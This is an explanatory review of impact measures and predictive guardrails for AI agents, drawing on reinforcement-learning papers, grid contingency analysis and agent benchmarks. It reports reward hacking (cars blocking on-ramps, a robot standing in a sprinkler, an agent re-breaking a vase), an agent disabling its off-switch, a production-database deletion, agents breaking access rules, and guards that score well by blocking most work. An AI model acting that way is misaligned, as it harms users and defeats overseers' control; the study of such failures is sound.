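Researchers have tried to measure the consequences of actions, mostly for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Some formulas compare the situations an agent gets into with those that arise under trusted behaviour. Others estimate how much an action changes what is still possible. Researchers usually subtract the result from the agent's reward as a penalty, but a reviewer could calculate the same number for a proposed plan.

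### Unusual actions and unusual states

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The simplest way to keep a new policy close to a base policy is to penalise action-distribution divergence. For each state the new policy reaches, this compares the two policies' probabilities for the next action, then averages the differences. Chatbot developers routinely use one version, the KL divergence:

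KL = sum over actions of p × ln(p/q)

Here p is an action's probability under the new policy and q its probability under the base policy.

The alternative is to compare occupancy measures, which record how much of its time each policy spends in each state, or taking each action in each state:

occupancy(s, a) = (1 − γ) × expected sum over steps t of γᵗ × [1 if the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, otherwise 0]

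The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count for less. The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to 1. The chi-squared divergence between two occupancy measures is

χ² = sum of (new occupancy − base occupancy)² / base occupancy

Because of the division, time spent in a state that the base policy rarely reaches adds a lot to χ², and time spent in a state that it never reaches makes χ² infinite.

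Suppose an agent starts in a room with a one-way door. At each step in the room, the base policy has a 1% chance of going through the door, and a new policy has a 2% chance. The chi-squared divergence between these action probabilities is about 0.01. But if the discount factor γ is 0.99, the base policy spends about half its discounted time beyond the door and the new policy spends about two thirds. The divergence between their occupancy measures is therefore about 0.11. If the probabilities are 0.01% and 0.02% and γ is 0.9999, the action divergence falls to about 0.0001, while the occupancy divergence is still about 0.11.

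### Slightly less insulin

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows the same effect in a simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes. A program monitors a patient's glucose and gives insulin. The true reward is the patient's health, but the program learns from a proxy reward that puts the cost of insulin first. One policy acted much like the base policy, except that it was more likely to give slightly less insulin. The patient's typical glucose levels still ended up far outside the healthy range.

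Laidlaw and colleagues prove that an occupancy penalty can rule out this kind of failure. Let r be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. If both gains are in standard deviations, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.5 and a χ² of 0.36, the true reward must rise by at least 0.175. If χ² is 1, the lower bound is −0.125, so the true reward might fall. The guarantee applies only to policies that stick to what the base policy sometimes does. The paper also constructs cases where the formula can't guarantee an improvement even though a better policy exists, because the lower bound never rises above zero.

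Another theorem in the paper rules out a similar guarantee for almost any penalty on actions, including the KL and chi-squared versions, however the designer scales it. For each such penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy raises the penalised score and lowers the true reward. The environment resembles the one-way door, with a proxy reward that is higher on the far side, a true reward that is higher on the near side, and a difference in actions too small for the penalty to matter. Action penalties can still work in particular environments, but they are not reliable in general.

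The researchers tested both kinds of penalty in five environments:

- In traffic control, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is short journeys. Without a penalty, the cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could move freely.
- In a pandemic simulation, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out some political costs.
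- The glucose simulation is the one described above.
- In chatbot training, a small model of human preferences serves as the proxy for a larger, more reliable one.
- In a gridworld (a simple world made of squares), a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

The table gives the median true reward from five training runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better.

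| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action KL | State-action occupancy χ² | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

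For glucose, the action penalty prevented the disaster but did slightly worse than the base policy. The occupancy penalty closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, but only about 11% of that gap in the pandemic simulation. The chatbot result can't show whether it is better to compare actions or states, because the two divergences are identical when an agent gives one response to each prompt.

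Traffic control was an exception. There, the chi-squared penalty that compares only states scored −2.18, barely better than the base policy and worse than both action penalties, which scored −1.29 (chi-squared) and −1.33 (KL). The theorem covers the state-based penalty only when the reward doesn't depend on the action. A reviewer therefore shouldn't ignore actions altogether.

These scores also somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because choosing the best penalty weight requires knowing the true reward, and a developer who knew that would have less need for a proxy. However, occupancy penalties seemed to work over a wider range of weights than action penalties, which makes a wrong guess less harmful.

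### When no penalty weight works

An occupancy penalty may have no suitable weight. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (June 2026) compared three policies in each of four gridworlds: a safe policy, one that exploited the faulty reward, and the desired policy, trained on the true reward. They then looked for a weight that would rank the desired policy above the other two.

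In a world called Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should collect diamonds, but a switch makes rocks seem worth far more. The desired policy did not rank first in any of ten training runs, whatever the weight and whichever of four versions of the comparison the researchers used. The success rate was 0–30% in a tomato-watering world, 0–60% in a box-moving world and 40–100% in a world where the supervisor is sometimes absent.

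In an invented example, the desired policy earns 10 more than the safe one and has a divergence of 5 from it, while the exploiting policy earns 30 more than the safe one and has a divergence of 8. The desired policy beats the safe one only if the weight on divergence is below 2, and beats the exploiting one only if the weight is above about 6.7, so no weight makes the desired policy score highest.

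Opryshko and colleagues were arguing for their own method, and they compared already trained policies instead of training new ones with the penalty. A policy between the three might have done better. Their result is also compatible with the theorem, which protects against doing worse than the base policy but doesn't guarantee the best one.

Comparing states gives a reviewer a clear advantage in a case like PocketOS. Even where deletion commands are routine, ordinary operation never leaves a live service without its production database, so χ² would be infinite. But the reviewer would have to know which volume the command deletes. A successful product launch can also produce a state that has never occurred, so a high divergence is a reason to look closer but doesn't by itself show harm.

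### Comparing the world with and without the AI

A new kind of task may have no base policy worth imitating. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggest comparing the world with one in which the AI never ran. The AI would maximise

U = u − μR

where u is how well it does its task, R is its impact and μ is the weight on that impact. To make the baseline precise, they imagine that a signal turns the AI on and has a tiny chance of failing on the way. The AI then compares the likely futures if the signal arrives with those if it fails.

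They suggest describing the world with millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that took control of the world's resources would probably disturb many of them. One possible measure is

R = the largest value, over all descriptions w, of |P(w if the AI is on) − P(w if the AI is off)|

If some description has a 30% chance without the AI and a 45% chance with it, R is at least 0.15.

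This formula can miss large changes when the outcomes are uncertain. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely weather patterns without the AI, all with enough rain for crops. With the AI there are 1,000 different, equally likely patterns, all bringing drought. Each pattern's probability changes by only 0.001, so R is 0.001. Adding up these differences would reveal the change. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula only as one option and mention softer versions.

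Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. They acknowledge that μ is hard to choose. A designer could start with a weight so high that the AI does nothing and reduce it gradually, but the AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There might even be no safe setting, because people would notice and discuss anything the AI did, and this could affect policy and the economy.

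Armstrong and Levinstein also show that two AIs with low individual impact can have a large effect together. A low-impact AI would refuse to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, since saving the Earth is a large change. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore imagine one AI that calculates the horizontal coordinate and another that calculates the vertical one, each acting as if the other were switched off. Neither coordinate is useful alone, so each AI judges its own impact to be low, yet together they deflect the asteroid. The designers want the large effect in this case, but a reviewer who scored each agent's contribution separately could miss a harmful effect in the same way.

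### Counting what an action puts out of reach

Relative reachability measures impact by what the agent can no longer bring about. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as

reach(x, y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y. If γ is 1 and nothing is random, reachability is 1 when the agent can get there at all and 0 when it can't. The penalty compares the current state with a baseline state:

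penalty = average over all states s of max(reach(baseline, s) − reach(current, s), 0)

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its real task. For each one, Q(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty is

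penalty = sum over goals of |Q(s, a) − Q(s, do nothing)|

The agent's adjusted reward is

task reward − λ × penalty / scale

where the scale is usually the sum of Q(s, do nothing) over all the goals, and λ is the penalty weight.

### One button and eight rooms

Suppose a building has eight rooms in a row, and the agent stands in room 1 beside a button. Pressing the button permanently locks the door between rooms 4 and 5. The agent can also permanently scratch the floor of room 1. A state consists of the agent's location, whether the door is locked and whether the floor is scratched. There are 8 × 2 = 16 states with the door unlocked and 4 × 2 = 8 with it locked, since the agent can then only be in the first four rooms, for a total of 24.

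If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still reach all 24 states. If γ is 1, relative reachability gives these scores:

- Walking to room 2 scores 0, because the agent can walk back.
- Pressing the button leaves 8 states within reach and removes 16, so it scores 16/24, or about 0.67.
- Scratching the floor removes the 12 states without a scratch, so it scores 12/24, or 0.5.

Suppose there are eight auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if the agent reaches a particular room, with no discount. If the agent does nothing, it can still achieve all eight, so the scale is 8. Pressing the button makes four impossible to achieve, so the scaled penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. Walking and scratching both have a penalty of 0.

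Both measures detect the impact of pressing the button, although pressing it takes one step and walking to room 8 takes seven. With a λ of 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the agent would lose about 0.33 of reward for pressing it. It wouldn't press the button to gain 0.1, but it would if that were the only way to earn a task reward of 1.

Relative reachability penalizes the scratch nearly as much as losing half the building, because any permanent change makes every state without that change unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. Attainable utility avoids the problem here only because none of the eight goals concerns the floor. If all eight goals were in rooms 1 to 4, it would give the button a score of 0.

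### Choosing the baseline

Both measures depend on the baseline that the current situation is compared with. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in gridworlds, and two gave the agent bad incentives.

When an impact measure uses the starting state as its baseline, the agent tries to stop changes it didn't cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the dish off the belt, because the person eating it would have counted as a change from the starting state.

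Another baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. In a test of this baseline, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. Under most versions of the penalty, it took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent and the penalty therefore counted saving it as an impact.

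The stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action only with doing nothing at that step, avoided both problems. With this baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility performed well on the sushi and vase tests, and on a third test in which the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner.

Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests, and their full method passed them all. In one, the agent would be shut down after two steps unless it disabled an off-switch. The agent using relative reachability disabled the switch, because that measure penalises only lost options and an agent has more options when it stays on. The agent using attainable utility accepted the shutdown, because that measure penalises gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass too if it uses the same baseline and also penalises gains.

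They also found that the auxiliary goals didn't have to resemble the designers' real concerns. Five randomly generated reward functions were enough to produce cautious behaviour. This is encouraging for designers who can't list everything they care about, but these worlds contained only a few objects, and almost any random goal would depend on them.

Comparing only one step at a time can miss delayed effects. Suppose the button locks the door after 30 steps. Just after pressing it, the agent still has time to reach every room, so the attainable utility penalty is 0. Waiting after that adds no further penalty, since waiting is the baseline. To detect the effect, the calculation has to follow both futures, with and without the button press, until the door locks. Turner and colleagues looked up to nine steps ahead in worlds that lasted at most 20 steps, which would be too few to detect this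 lock. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later steps, giving distant ones less weight.

Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent stops steering, the car crashes, so spilling coffee over the seats adds no penalty when compared with that outcome. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a default is hard to define for every task.

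Both studies used tiny worlds, and the versions that worked best relied on perfect models of those worlds. Krakovna and colleagues also chose each penalty weight by checking how well the agent did on the designers' true objective, which the agent couldn't observe. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) name three limitations of the original attainable utility method: someone has to work out the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, there is no principled way to set λ, and nothing guarantees how often bad outcomes will occur. They replace the calculated results with scores from any source, such as smaller language models, and adjust λ after each observed outcome. In tests on coding tasks and games, the rate of bad outcomes came close to the chosen target. But a target for the average rate offers little protection against a single disaster,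 because λ rises only after the loss.

### The butterfly-effect objection

The butterfly effect makes it hard to use such measures outside a gridworld. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, points out that a sneeze slightly affects atoms in distant galaxies through gravity. If even one process on Earth is chaotic enough, the sneeze will greatly alter the later movements of atoms. A measure that counted all these changes would give every plan a very high score and could not single out the dangerous ones. But a safe measure has to cover every change people might care about, because a clever planner could exploit any gap.

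The eight-room example shows both sides of the problem. Suppose the state description also includes the complete history of the weather, and any action by the agent changes the weather from then on. Of the states the agent could reach after doing nothing, the table shows what share each action makes unreachable under each description.

| What the description includes | Walk to room 2 | Scratch the floor | Press the button |
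|---|---|---|---|
| Room, door, floor and weather history | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Room, door and floor | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| Room only | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Only whether the agent is in room 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the finest description, the agent gets the maximum penalty unless it does nothing, while with the coarsest it can lock half the building without any penalty. The two descriptions in between are useful, but choosing between them requires deciding whether the floor matters.

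### Leaving out the irrelevant details

The most direct reply is to use a coarser description that leaves out the positions of air molecules and keeps, for example, the average temperature of a region. Armstrong and Levinstein do this with a long list of measurements, and argue that each added measurement makes it harder to find a harmful plan that leaves all of them undisturbed.

But someone has to choose the measurements. In the 2019 online discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, the researcher Daniel Filan argued that computers give off heat, which changes the weather and eventually whom people meet and which children they have. To ignore such changes and still detect harm, a measure might need a description of the world very close to the one people use when they judge what is good. Teaching an AI that description might take as much human input as teaching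 it people's values directly, which would make the impact measure unnecessary. Filan called this more of an impression than a belief.

In the same discussion, Krakovna accepted that a useful measure probably can't be entirely independent of human values. She argued that it only has to be easier to build than a complete account of those values. One option is to limit the AI to details that people can perceive, but that would leave out dangers such as an invisible poisonous gas.

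Choosing what to include is easier for a reviewer of software plans than for a designer who wants to cover the whole world. A description of a company's database clearly needs to include backups and customers' access, but not the positions of air molecules. The reviewer can still leave out something important, such as who is allowed to read the data. An agent that copied every customer's record to a public website would then score 0, because nothing had been lost.

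### Counting only predictable effects

Another reply is to count expected effects instead of actual ones. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins by one vote. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that the breakfast was still a low-impact choice, because many minor things could have swung the election and nobody could have predicted that the breakfast would.

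An action's expected effect can mean the expected size of the change it causes or the change in the expected outcome. Suppose a sneeze shifts a distant storm 500 kilometres east or west, with equal probability. The expected size of the shift is 500 kilometres, but the storm's expected position doesn't change. Yudkowsky's objection applies to a measure that uses the expected size. A measure that compares the chances of each outcome with and without the sneeze avoids the objection, provided the storm was already equally likely to go either way.

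This works for accidents but is less reliable for a planner that can predict more than its reviewer. Suppose the reviewer thinks Alice has a 50% chance of winning whichever breakfast the voter has. The planner has studied the voter and knows that her chance is 85% with apricots and 15% with biscuits. The reviewer would calculate that the choice of breakfast has no expected effect, while the planner would calculate a difference of 70 percentage points. Experiments on chaotic systems have shown that a controller can deliberately steer them in this way when it can measure them well enough.

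The calculation should therefore use the planner's forecast, but the reviewer may have no reliable way to obtain it. Armstrong and Levinstein worry about what would happen if their AI, which calculates its own penalty, altered the part of itself that estimates probabilities. Krakovna warned in the 2019 discussion that exempting butterfly effects from the penalty might encourage an AI to cause them on purpose. The easiest solution she saw was to limit the AI's ability to predict the effects of its actions, which would also make it less useful.

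### Measuring what the agent can still achieve

Krakovna replied that chaos makes it impossible to return the world to an earlier state, but not impossible to preserve options. Breaking a vase makes the goal of having a vase harder to achieve, whatever the weather does afterwards. In the eight rooms, the attainable utility scores remain 0 for walking and 0.5 for the button even if the state includes the weather history, because the eight goals concern only rooms.

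This is the most convincing of the three replies, but it depends on which goals are used. Krakovna expected random goals to work badly outside simple worlds, because most would reward particular arrangements of air molecules. She thought a broad sample of things people care about would be easier to assemble than a full account of human values. She also suggested testing the measures in more complex environments, such as Atari games.

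Even with well-chosen goals, these formulas measure what the agent can achieve and count other people's abilities only indirectly. Suppose an agent makes a one-line change that locks 10,000 users out of a service, and it can reverse the change at any time. With no discount, relative reachability gives the change a score of 0 because the agent can still reach every earlier state, but the users remain locked out until the agent acts. At PocketOS, the measure would make the opposite error. It would treat the loss of the database as permanent because the agent could not restore it, although Railway was able to recover the data.

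Participants in the 2019 discussion also doubted that a measure could be both safe and useful. One of them quoted the researcher Rohin Shah, who thought it would be hard to find a measure that doesn't depend on human values, prevents every catastrophe and still lets the AI do useful work. A reviewer can use a measure that does depend on human values, because a company already knows a good deal about what it wants to protect.

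### What a reviewer needs to use these measures

A reviewer could apply the idea behind attainable utility by hand. Suppose the reviewer of the ten-step database migration described earlier lists three abilities the company wants to keep: serving customers, recovering any customer's original record, and returning to the old database within an hour. The table shows what each of five steps removes, compared with skipping only that step.

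| Step | Lines | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Set blank contact preferences to "may email" | 1 | None |
| 6. Let the comparison pass if up to 2% of records differ | 1 | None |
| 7. Rename fields in 400 reports | 3,500 | None |
| 9. Remove the code that reads the old format | 700 | Returning within an hour |
| 10. Delete the old database and its backups | 3 | Recovering original records |

The table correctly separates the deletion from the much larger renaming job. It leaves out the unwanted emails that step 4 causes, because no item on the list covers customers' consent. The list of things that matter has to come from people who know the business, and it should include the company's obligations to others as well as its abilities.

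The baseline also affects which step counts as removing an ability. By step 10, the company can no longer return to the old database within an hour, so the deletion doesn't count as removing that ability. If the deletion came first, it would remove two abilities, and removing the code would then remove none. To avoid depending on the order, the reviewer can also compare the whole plan with leaving the old system in place. If leaving things alone would do harm, the comparison should be with the safest available alternative.

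Finally, the reviewer needs a world model, a way to predict what each step will lead to. Step 6, for example, removes nothing when it runs and does its damage only through step 10. An exact calculation over all possible states is infeasible even for modest systems. Thirty on/off settings produce about a billion states, and relative reachability compares every pair of them, or about 10¹⁸ pairs. A reviewer has to use a simplified model, and the score will omit any effect that the model fails to predict.

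## Forecasting a plan's outcomes before it runs

A reviewer who has a model of a system can try a plan on the model before anyone tries it on the system. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Write down the outcomes that must not occur, such as losing a customer's only record or overloading a power line.
2. Use the model to forecast the effects of each step and of the whole plan.
3. Forecast what would happen without the plan, or with one step left out, and compare.
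4. If a forbidden outcome appears or becomes more likely, block the step or send it back for revision.

Forecasting a plan's outcomes avoids relying on how large each step looks, but it requires a good model. Engineers can calculate power grid flows from well-known equations, while checks on AI agents usually rely on another AI system's forecast.

### Contingency analysis in power grids

When a power line fails, the electricity it carried shifts to other lines. If one of those overloads, automatic protection disconnects it too, and the failure can spread into a blackout. Operators therefore use contingency analysis to calculate in advance what each possible failure would cause.

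*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes how North American control rooms forecast the effects of losing a piece of equipment. The software starts with a model of the grid, updated with live measurements. It removes one line, transformer, generator or circuit breaker from the model, calculates the new flows and voltages, and compares them with the limits of the remaining equipment. It then puts that component back and removes the next one. Engineers call this the N-1 test because the grid has N components and one is missing. The software also tests some plausible double failures, such as the loss of two lines on the same tower.

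One run for the grid that serves the western United States can cover more than 9,000 cases. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, requires an assessment at least every 30 minutes, and most operators do one every five minutes.

In one example from a training simulator, three power lines connect Seattle and Renton. One is out of service, and the other two each carry about 70% of their limit. An operator might estimate that if one of them failed, the last would carry 140% of its limit, while the software calculates about 135%. Both lines are still working, but the operator now knows that losing either one could start a cascade. The operator works out a remedy, tests it on the model against the current state and other possible failures, and submits it to a regional coordinator for approval.

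Size still plays some part. Operators usually leave out generators below 50 megawatts and equipment rated at 99 kilovolts or less.

The calculation shows where the grid would settle after a failure, but assumes that it would get there safely. It also generally doesn't simulate what happens if the failure causes other equipment to disconnect. If the software can't find a solution, operators treat the case as a possible voltage collapse until an engineer has investigated it. The same rule makes sense for AI plans, because a forecast that produces no result isn't evidence that a step is safe.

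Testing one failure at a time can also miss combinations. A grid with 9,000 components has about 40 million pairs, so operators test only the pairs they consider credible. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal had a blackout. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, attributed it to cumulative circumstances that "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". The operator had an interest in that conclusion, but the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, also found several interacting causes. High voltage made generators disconnect, which raised the voltage further. Three groups of disconnections removed about 2,000 megawatts within 20 seconds. The report also lists as a cause the loss of generators smaller than one megawatt, such as household solar panels, which a 50-megawatt threshold would exclude.

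Forecasts can also arrive too late. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which two Spanish power companies paid for, notes that control-room tools typically run every five or ten minutes and that rapid switching can outpace them. Operators made more than 100 manual switching actions on the morning of the blackout. But no public report describes the Spanish control room's forecasting tools or how they performed, so the blackout is not clear evidence that a forecast failed.

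### Predictive guardrails for AI agents

A predictive guardrail applies a similar idea to an AI agent, using a model to forecast the effects of an action and block it if necessary before it runs. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEPRED*, give the example of an agent that has to get a project's code running and upgrades the computer's main copy of Python. The upgrade looks harmless and fixes the immediate problem, but it breaks other programs that need the old version. Repairing them can require reinstalling the whole system.

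The SafePred guardrail first uses a language model to turn safety documents into a list of policies. Before each action, it gives a language model the current screen state, the task, the recent steps and the proposed action. This model predicts the action's immediate effect and, in general terms, its later consequences, such as an irreversible obstacle. It then lists the policies the action would violate, and a fixed rule converts the list into a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes a different action.

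Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o. On OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, the agent followed the policies in 99% of tasks, up from 87%, and completed 35%, up from 22%. On WASP, which hides malicious instructions in web pages, it followed the policies in 98% of tasks, up from 55%, and completed 98%, up from 63%.

There is much less evidence on delayed harm, the problem SafePred was built to solve. The published percentages imply that only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks tested it. The agent followed the policies in 41 of these tasks without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. With a general safety prompt, the agent also followed them in all 44, but it completed only one task. The paper reports a 35% completion rate with SafePred, but no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives that percentage. The paper's other figures imply that the agent completed 11 tasks with SafePred,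 compared with 10 without a guardrail.

In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) wanted a faster check that could also recognise danger building up over several steps. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and later create a public link to that folder. Each step can look routine, but together they expose the file.

DreamGuard uses a small neural network instead of a written forecast. The network keeps a numerical summary of everything the agent has done and predicts how the proposed action would change that summary. It then uses the prediction to calculate two scores, one for immediate danger and one for accumulating risk. Lin and colleagues set the alarm thresholds using runs known to be safe, so that few of those runs would trigger an alarm. A check takes about 25 milliseconds on average.

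On the kind of task used to train it, DreamGuard caught 96% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 4% of safe ones. Judging by the percentages, that test probably included only about 27 unsafe runs and 27 safe ones. On three other sets of tasks, it caught 74–77% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 10–29% of safe ones. When used with a working agent based on GPT-5.1, it had a safety rate of 73% and a utility rate of 90%, the best combination among the guardrails tested.

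Lin and colleagues also retested SafePred, which flagged only 15–38% of unsafe runs and took 7 to 19 seconds per check. They were testing a competitor, mostly on different tasks, and they used a different measure. The original 99% compliance rate includes tasks in which the agent would have behaved safely anyway, while the retest counts only unsafe runs. A reviewer who took the original rate to mean that SafePred catches 99% of dangerous actions would greatly overestimate it.

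### What forecasts add

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined how much the forecasts themselves contribute. They compared three levels of involvement:

- **No forecast:** the agent acts on its own judgement.
- **Optional forecast:** the agent may ask for a forecast of an action and may ignore it.
- **Enforced forecast:** a guard checks each eligible action and blocks it if the predicted risk is too high. The agent then revises the action, and the guard checks it again.

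The researchers tested four agent models in two environments. HarnessAudit contains digital office tasks with limits on which tools, files and information the agent may use, and IS-Bench contains simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan. In the main tests, the same model acted as both agent and forecaster.

The table gives the results for the digital tasks. Safety adherence starts at 100 and falls when the agent violates a limit. Completion also runs from 0 to 100 and includes partial credit.

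| Agent model | Safety: none | Safety: optional | Safety: enforced | Completion: none | Completion: optional | Completion: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

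Enforced forecasts raised safety adherence for all four models, a better result than the paper's title suggests. But completion fell by about one point for Qwen, nearly five for GPT-5.6-Terra, and more than eight for GLM.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues used a separate baseline for each forecaster, so they report three results for Qwen without forecasts, ranging from 76.8 to 78.8. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is only slightly larger than that 2-point range.

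The household results are less encouraging. Enforced forecasts raised the share of runs in which Gemini could be confirmed to have finished the task safely from 20% to 33%, but the share fell from 28% to 21% for GLM and changed little for the other two models. Chance could explain much of this too, because GPT-5.6-Terra's share was 22% when optional forecasts were available and 27.5% when they were not, even though it never asked for one in the household tasks.

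Enforcement also raised the average number of tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) used per digital task from about 135,000 to about 850,000, or 6.3 times as many. For household tasks, the average roughly tripled.

Optional forecasts did little because agents often didn't request them or didn't use them well. In the digital environment, agents consulted the forecaster in 25–47% of runs. They changed the action after about 90% of the consultations that could be followed up, but the recorded rate of turning an unsafe action into a safe one was 0–20%.

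Some agents treated a low risk score as permission. In one run, an agent asked for a forecast after preparing a compliance report. The forecaster found no violation and the agent filed the report, but the evaluator recorded that the agent had broken an access rule.

In another run, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it. When the agent proposed pouring again, the strip was still on, but the forecaster put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the guard allowed the action.

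### Forecasts several steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues tested seven forecasters on recorded runs. For several of them, risk recall (the share of risky steps they identified) fell sharply when they had to forecast beyond the current action. Their overall accuracy often stayed fairly high because most steps were harmless. But in some tests, recall stayed relatively stable for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments.

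This test was harder in one respect than reviewing a written plan. The forecaster saw the history and the next action but not the actions that followed, so it had to guess what the agent would do as well as what would result. A reviewer with the complete plan knows the later steps, provided that the agent keeps to the plan, but long forecasts would still fail in a chaotic system.

More accurate information about the next step doesn't solve the problem by itself, because an action that looks safe when tested can still lead to a violation several steps later. In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment, and gave the agent the observed result instead of a forecast. Compared with ordinary enforced forecasts, this raised Gemini's safety adherence from 72.2 to 82.4 but slightly lowered Qwen's and GLM's.

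### Why wrong forecasts produced high safety scores

Zhao and colleagues also deliberately altered the forecasts, in one version replacing the explanation with unrelated text. Qwen's safety adherence rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that safety gains can persist without useful explanations. But the guard still had the forecaster's original judgement of whether the action was risky, so it could keep blocking the same kinds of action.

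The more revealing version reversed that judgement too. The guard now tended to block actions forecast as safe and allow those forecast as risky.

| Agent model | Safety: normal | Safety: reversed | Completion: normal | Completion: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 90.1 | 82.4 | 13.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 | 87.4 | 77.3 | 19.8 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 72.2 | 100.0 | 88.2 | 4.7 |

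A guard designed to be wrong thus scored higher on safety than the normal one. This is probably because most steps in an ordinary task are safe, so the reversed guard blocked most of the agent's work. For example, an agent that can't open a customer file can't send it to the wrong person.

A safety score that only deducts points for violations rewards inactivity, so a reviewer should first ask what an agent would score by doing nothing. On HarnessAudit, it would probably score close to 100. A score of 90 is therefore not impressive by itself and has to appear alongside task completion.

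A ratio of violations to completed work doesn't fully solve this either. Gemini with reversed forecasts lost no safety points, so its ratio would be perfect even though it completed almost nothing. The share of all tasks that an agent finishes safely is harder to inflate. Chen and colleagues report such a measure, and the general safety prompt scores poorly on it because the agent complied fully on the delayed-harm tasks but finished only one task in 44.

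Detection rates need to be read alongside false-alarm rates. When Lin and colleagues removed DreamGuard's memory of earlier steps, it caught every unsafe run in one set of tasks but also raised false alarms on 74% of the safe runs.

### The base-rate problem

Even a fairly good check can produce mostly false alarms when harmful steps are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps, 10 of them harmful, and a check catches 70% of the harmful steps but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 7 harmful steps and about 500 harmless ones.

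| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful steps | 7 | 3 |
| Harmless steps | about 500 | about 9,490 |

Only 7 of the 507 alarms, about 1.4%, are real, even though the check is 95% accurate. A check that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate, so accuracy is a nearly useless measure here.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is realistic. Chen and colleagues report that SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe steps in recorded WASP runs. At that rate, a harmless 50-step run would have a 90% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. In the example above, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.07% for half the alarms to be real.

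If a person needed five minutes to examine each alarm, the 507 alarms would take about 42 hours. That could be worthwhile if each of the seven harmful steps would destroy a database, but only if the person could still recognise the real alarms after seeing hundreds of false ones. Sending each alarm back to the agent instead saves the person's time but uses more computation, and the agent may abandon safe work.

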